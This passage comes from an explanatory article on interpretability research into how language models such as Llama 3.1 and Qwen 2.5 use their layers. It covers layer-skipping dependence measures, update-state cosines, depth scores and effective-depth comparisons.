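If a later layer normally adds a vector of length 5, and skipping layer s changes that vector by an amount of length 2, D is 2/5, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the later layer's update doesn't depend on layer s. The researchers take the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because the model may use some late layers only rarely.

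The main experiments ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, yet it affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers are therefore important, but they work largely independently of one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only at tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few layers near the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer's result can reach another position only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But a layer just past the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B still has nearly forty layers above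 it, so a lack of remaining layers can't explain a sharp drop at that depth. In logit lens readings, the model's prediction also starts to approach its final form at about this depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for reuse. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

D has a blind spot, which matters for claims about single concepts. Suppose a layer adds 100 features of equal strength at right angles to one another, and exactly one of them depends on layer s. Skipping s removes that feature, and D is only

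1/√100 = 0.1

The dependence is complete for that feature but hardly visible in the whole update. Taking the maximum over prompts doesn't help, because the other 99 features dilute the effect on every prompt. This may also partly explain why McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation as late as layer 23 of 32, since a small change in a whole vector can greatly change the score of one answer.

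### Writing, erasing and strengthening

Csordás and colleagues calculate the cosine between a layer's update, u = a(l) + m(l), and the state it is added to, h(l). They interpret a cosine of zero, where u is at right angles to h(l), as the layer writing something new. A negative cosine suggests that the layer erases part of what is already in the state, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens what is there.

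In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between each layer's update and the state is near zero at the first layer, where the model is probably gathering context from nearby tokens. It is then mostly positive, and later mostly negative until about the middle of the model, where it abruptly turns positive. This suggests that the second half reinforces what the state already contains. The updates in that half are also much smaller relative to the state, except in the last few layers.

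The researchers give two caveats. Features in superposition overlap, so this simple geometry may not carry over to real models. And if a layer writes something new while also erasing or strengthening something else, the new part doesn't show up. Take a state 4d and an update −d + 3p, where d and p are directions of length 1 at right angles. The cosine is

(4 × −1) / (4 × √10) ≈ −0.32

The negative cosine suggests erasure, although nine-tenths of the update's squared length is new. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the cosine. If the state is d + p and the layer adds d − p, the layer strengthens feature d and erases feature p, but the cosine is zero, as it would be if the layer had written a new feature.

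The switch in the middle of the network is good evidence that the layers before and after it behave differently. It is less clear what the first half does, because its layers could be adding many new features even though their cosines are negative.

### Harder questions and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in steps, a problem with more steps should involve more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of maths problems with graded difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts. They took 20 questions at each level. For each layer they measured its average effect e(l) on later layers at future tokens, and then calculated a depth score:

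depth score = [sum of l · e(l)] / [sum of e(l)]

The score rises when later layers matter more. It didn't rise with the difficulty of the problem or with the number of facts.

They also replaced the state of one token at a time with an uninformative average, to find the layer after which the model no longer uses that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B used all the tokens, including those needed only for later steps, until about the middle of the network. The result was less clear for a question that links two facts, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

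The researchers also compared a shallow model with a deep one by training linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers). They trained one map for every pair of layers, about 1,300 in total. States at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation.

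The result does not fully support that conclusion. Both models start from tokens and end with predictions, so their first layers are almost guaranteed to match each other, as are their last layers. A low average error shows only that most of the state is predictable. The deep model could compute something new in a small part of its state, and the layers would still match best at equal relative depth. The test also covers only one pair of models, as the researchers acknowledge.

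Depth certainly isn't useless. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored better even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width.

### Later tests

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They confirmed the division between the two halves and found that larger models use about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers either. These models probably reason better because they write more tokens, each of which gets its own pass through all the layers.

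Hu and colleagues define "effective depth" in three ways: as the layer where the cosine turns positive, where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, or where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final ones. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the effective depth depends heavily on the definition. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, and AIME24 is a set of competition maths problems.

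| Measure of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Distance halves | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Top tokens overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

On GSM8K, the model stops doing new work about 73% of the way through its layers by the first measure and 94% by the third. The researchers admit that the measures are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the second measure puts the stopping point at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Their claim that difficulty makes no difference may not fully hold, either. In five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the cosine turned positive three or four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag. This is weak evidence at most, because the logit-lens measures show no consistent shift and the tasks differ in more than difficulty.

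*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) disputes the idea of a fixed depth. According to the paper, early layers predict common tokens and later layers refine these predictions. Function words like "the" settle early, while content words, recalled facts and reasoning take more layers. This doesn't directly contradict the depth scores. A prediction can settle early even if every layer does the same amount of work, and depth can vary between easy and hard tokens without varying between easy and hard questions. The early predictions may also come partly from the method, since a readout would tend to show common tokens when a state contains little about the next word.

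*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) supports the view that most layers do similar work. It concludes that they behave more like an ensemble whose outputs are averaged, rather than building on one another's results. If n layers make independent estimates, averaging them reduces the squared error to 1/n of a single layer's, so each extra layer helps less than the one before.

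The pattern also appears in models trained on protein sequences. Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the layer-skipping test to 26 of these models from seven model families. Late layers usually had little effect on later computation, and in most families the pattern was clearer in larger models. In one family, ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers instead. Most of the models share the pattern despite different data and training goals, so its cause is probably something common to deep transformers.

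Training still seems to affect whether a model uses more layers for later steps of a problem. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these did. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so that a skill learned at one depth is available at others. It was also stronger when the models didn't have to predict the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on arithmetic did not clearly have this effect. The MoEUT result comes from four examples examined by hand, so it shows that the depth a model uses can vary with the problem, but not how reliably it does.

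### Traced steps and average depth

These findings seem to conflict with the traced route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which takes two steps. The two can be reconciled, because a short circuit would barely move the depth score. Suppose that layers 1 to 40 each have an importance of 1 and later layers have none. The score is 20.5. If a question with an extra step doubles the importance of layer 35, the score becomes

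(820 + 35) / 41 ≈ 20.9

A shift of less than half a layer would be hard to detect with 20 questions per level. The score also counts only effects on future tokens, so it leaves out anything the model combines at the last position just before it answers.

However, a traced example can't show how often models work this way, and even the Dallas graph has a shortcut to the answer. Csordás and colleagues found no model that uses more layers of computation when a problem has more steps, but they don't deny that circuits span several layers.

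The evidence is mixed on whether models work through the steps of a calculation in order across their layers. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of a short calculation reached the top of the Jacobian lens rankings in the order the calculation requires, but Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use all the numbers over the same range of layers. The models and methods differ too much to say which result is typical.

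### The predictions of the three readings

Removing the first layer ruins the output, but removing any other single layer does not, so the layers do not build a concept in strict steps that are each essential. A milder form of stepwise building is still plausible in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, where a layer's update changes a great deal when an earlier layer is missing.

To check whether that influence is direct, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer. For future tokens, they found strong direct effects only between scattered pairs of layers, some far apart. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model and recomputing everything after it had much broader effects. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the layers in between, as stepwise building requires. The scattered pairs are evidence that some later layers also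 reuse an earlier layer's output directly.

Qwen 3 32B was the exception among the models Csordás and colleagues tested, and direct reuse fits it better. Its early layers seem to make little use of what other early layers computed at previous tokens. Their results accumulate in the running state until about layer 40 of 64, where the model begins to combine them and a single layer collects most of the information from earlier tokens.

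Removing or swapping middle layers does little harm, as gradual amendment predicts. But in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer mostly has no noticeable effect on the next layer's update. It should have one if each layer corrected the errors left by the previous one, so these layers seem to make separate contributions to the same prediction more than they correct one another.

In the second half of such a model, a refinement chain of matched features is therefore more likely to follow a feature that the skip connections carry and several layers strengthen separately than one that each layer computes from the previous version. D is too coarse to show which is happening for any particular feature. In the first half, where layers depend more on one another, a chain could describe real steps, but confirming them would still require removing the individual features.
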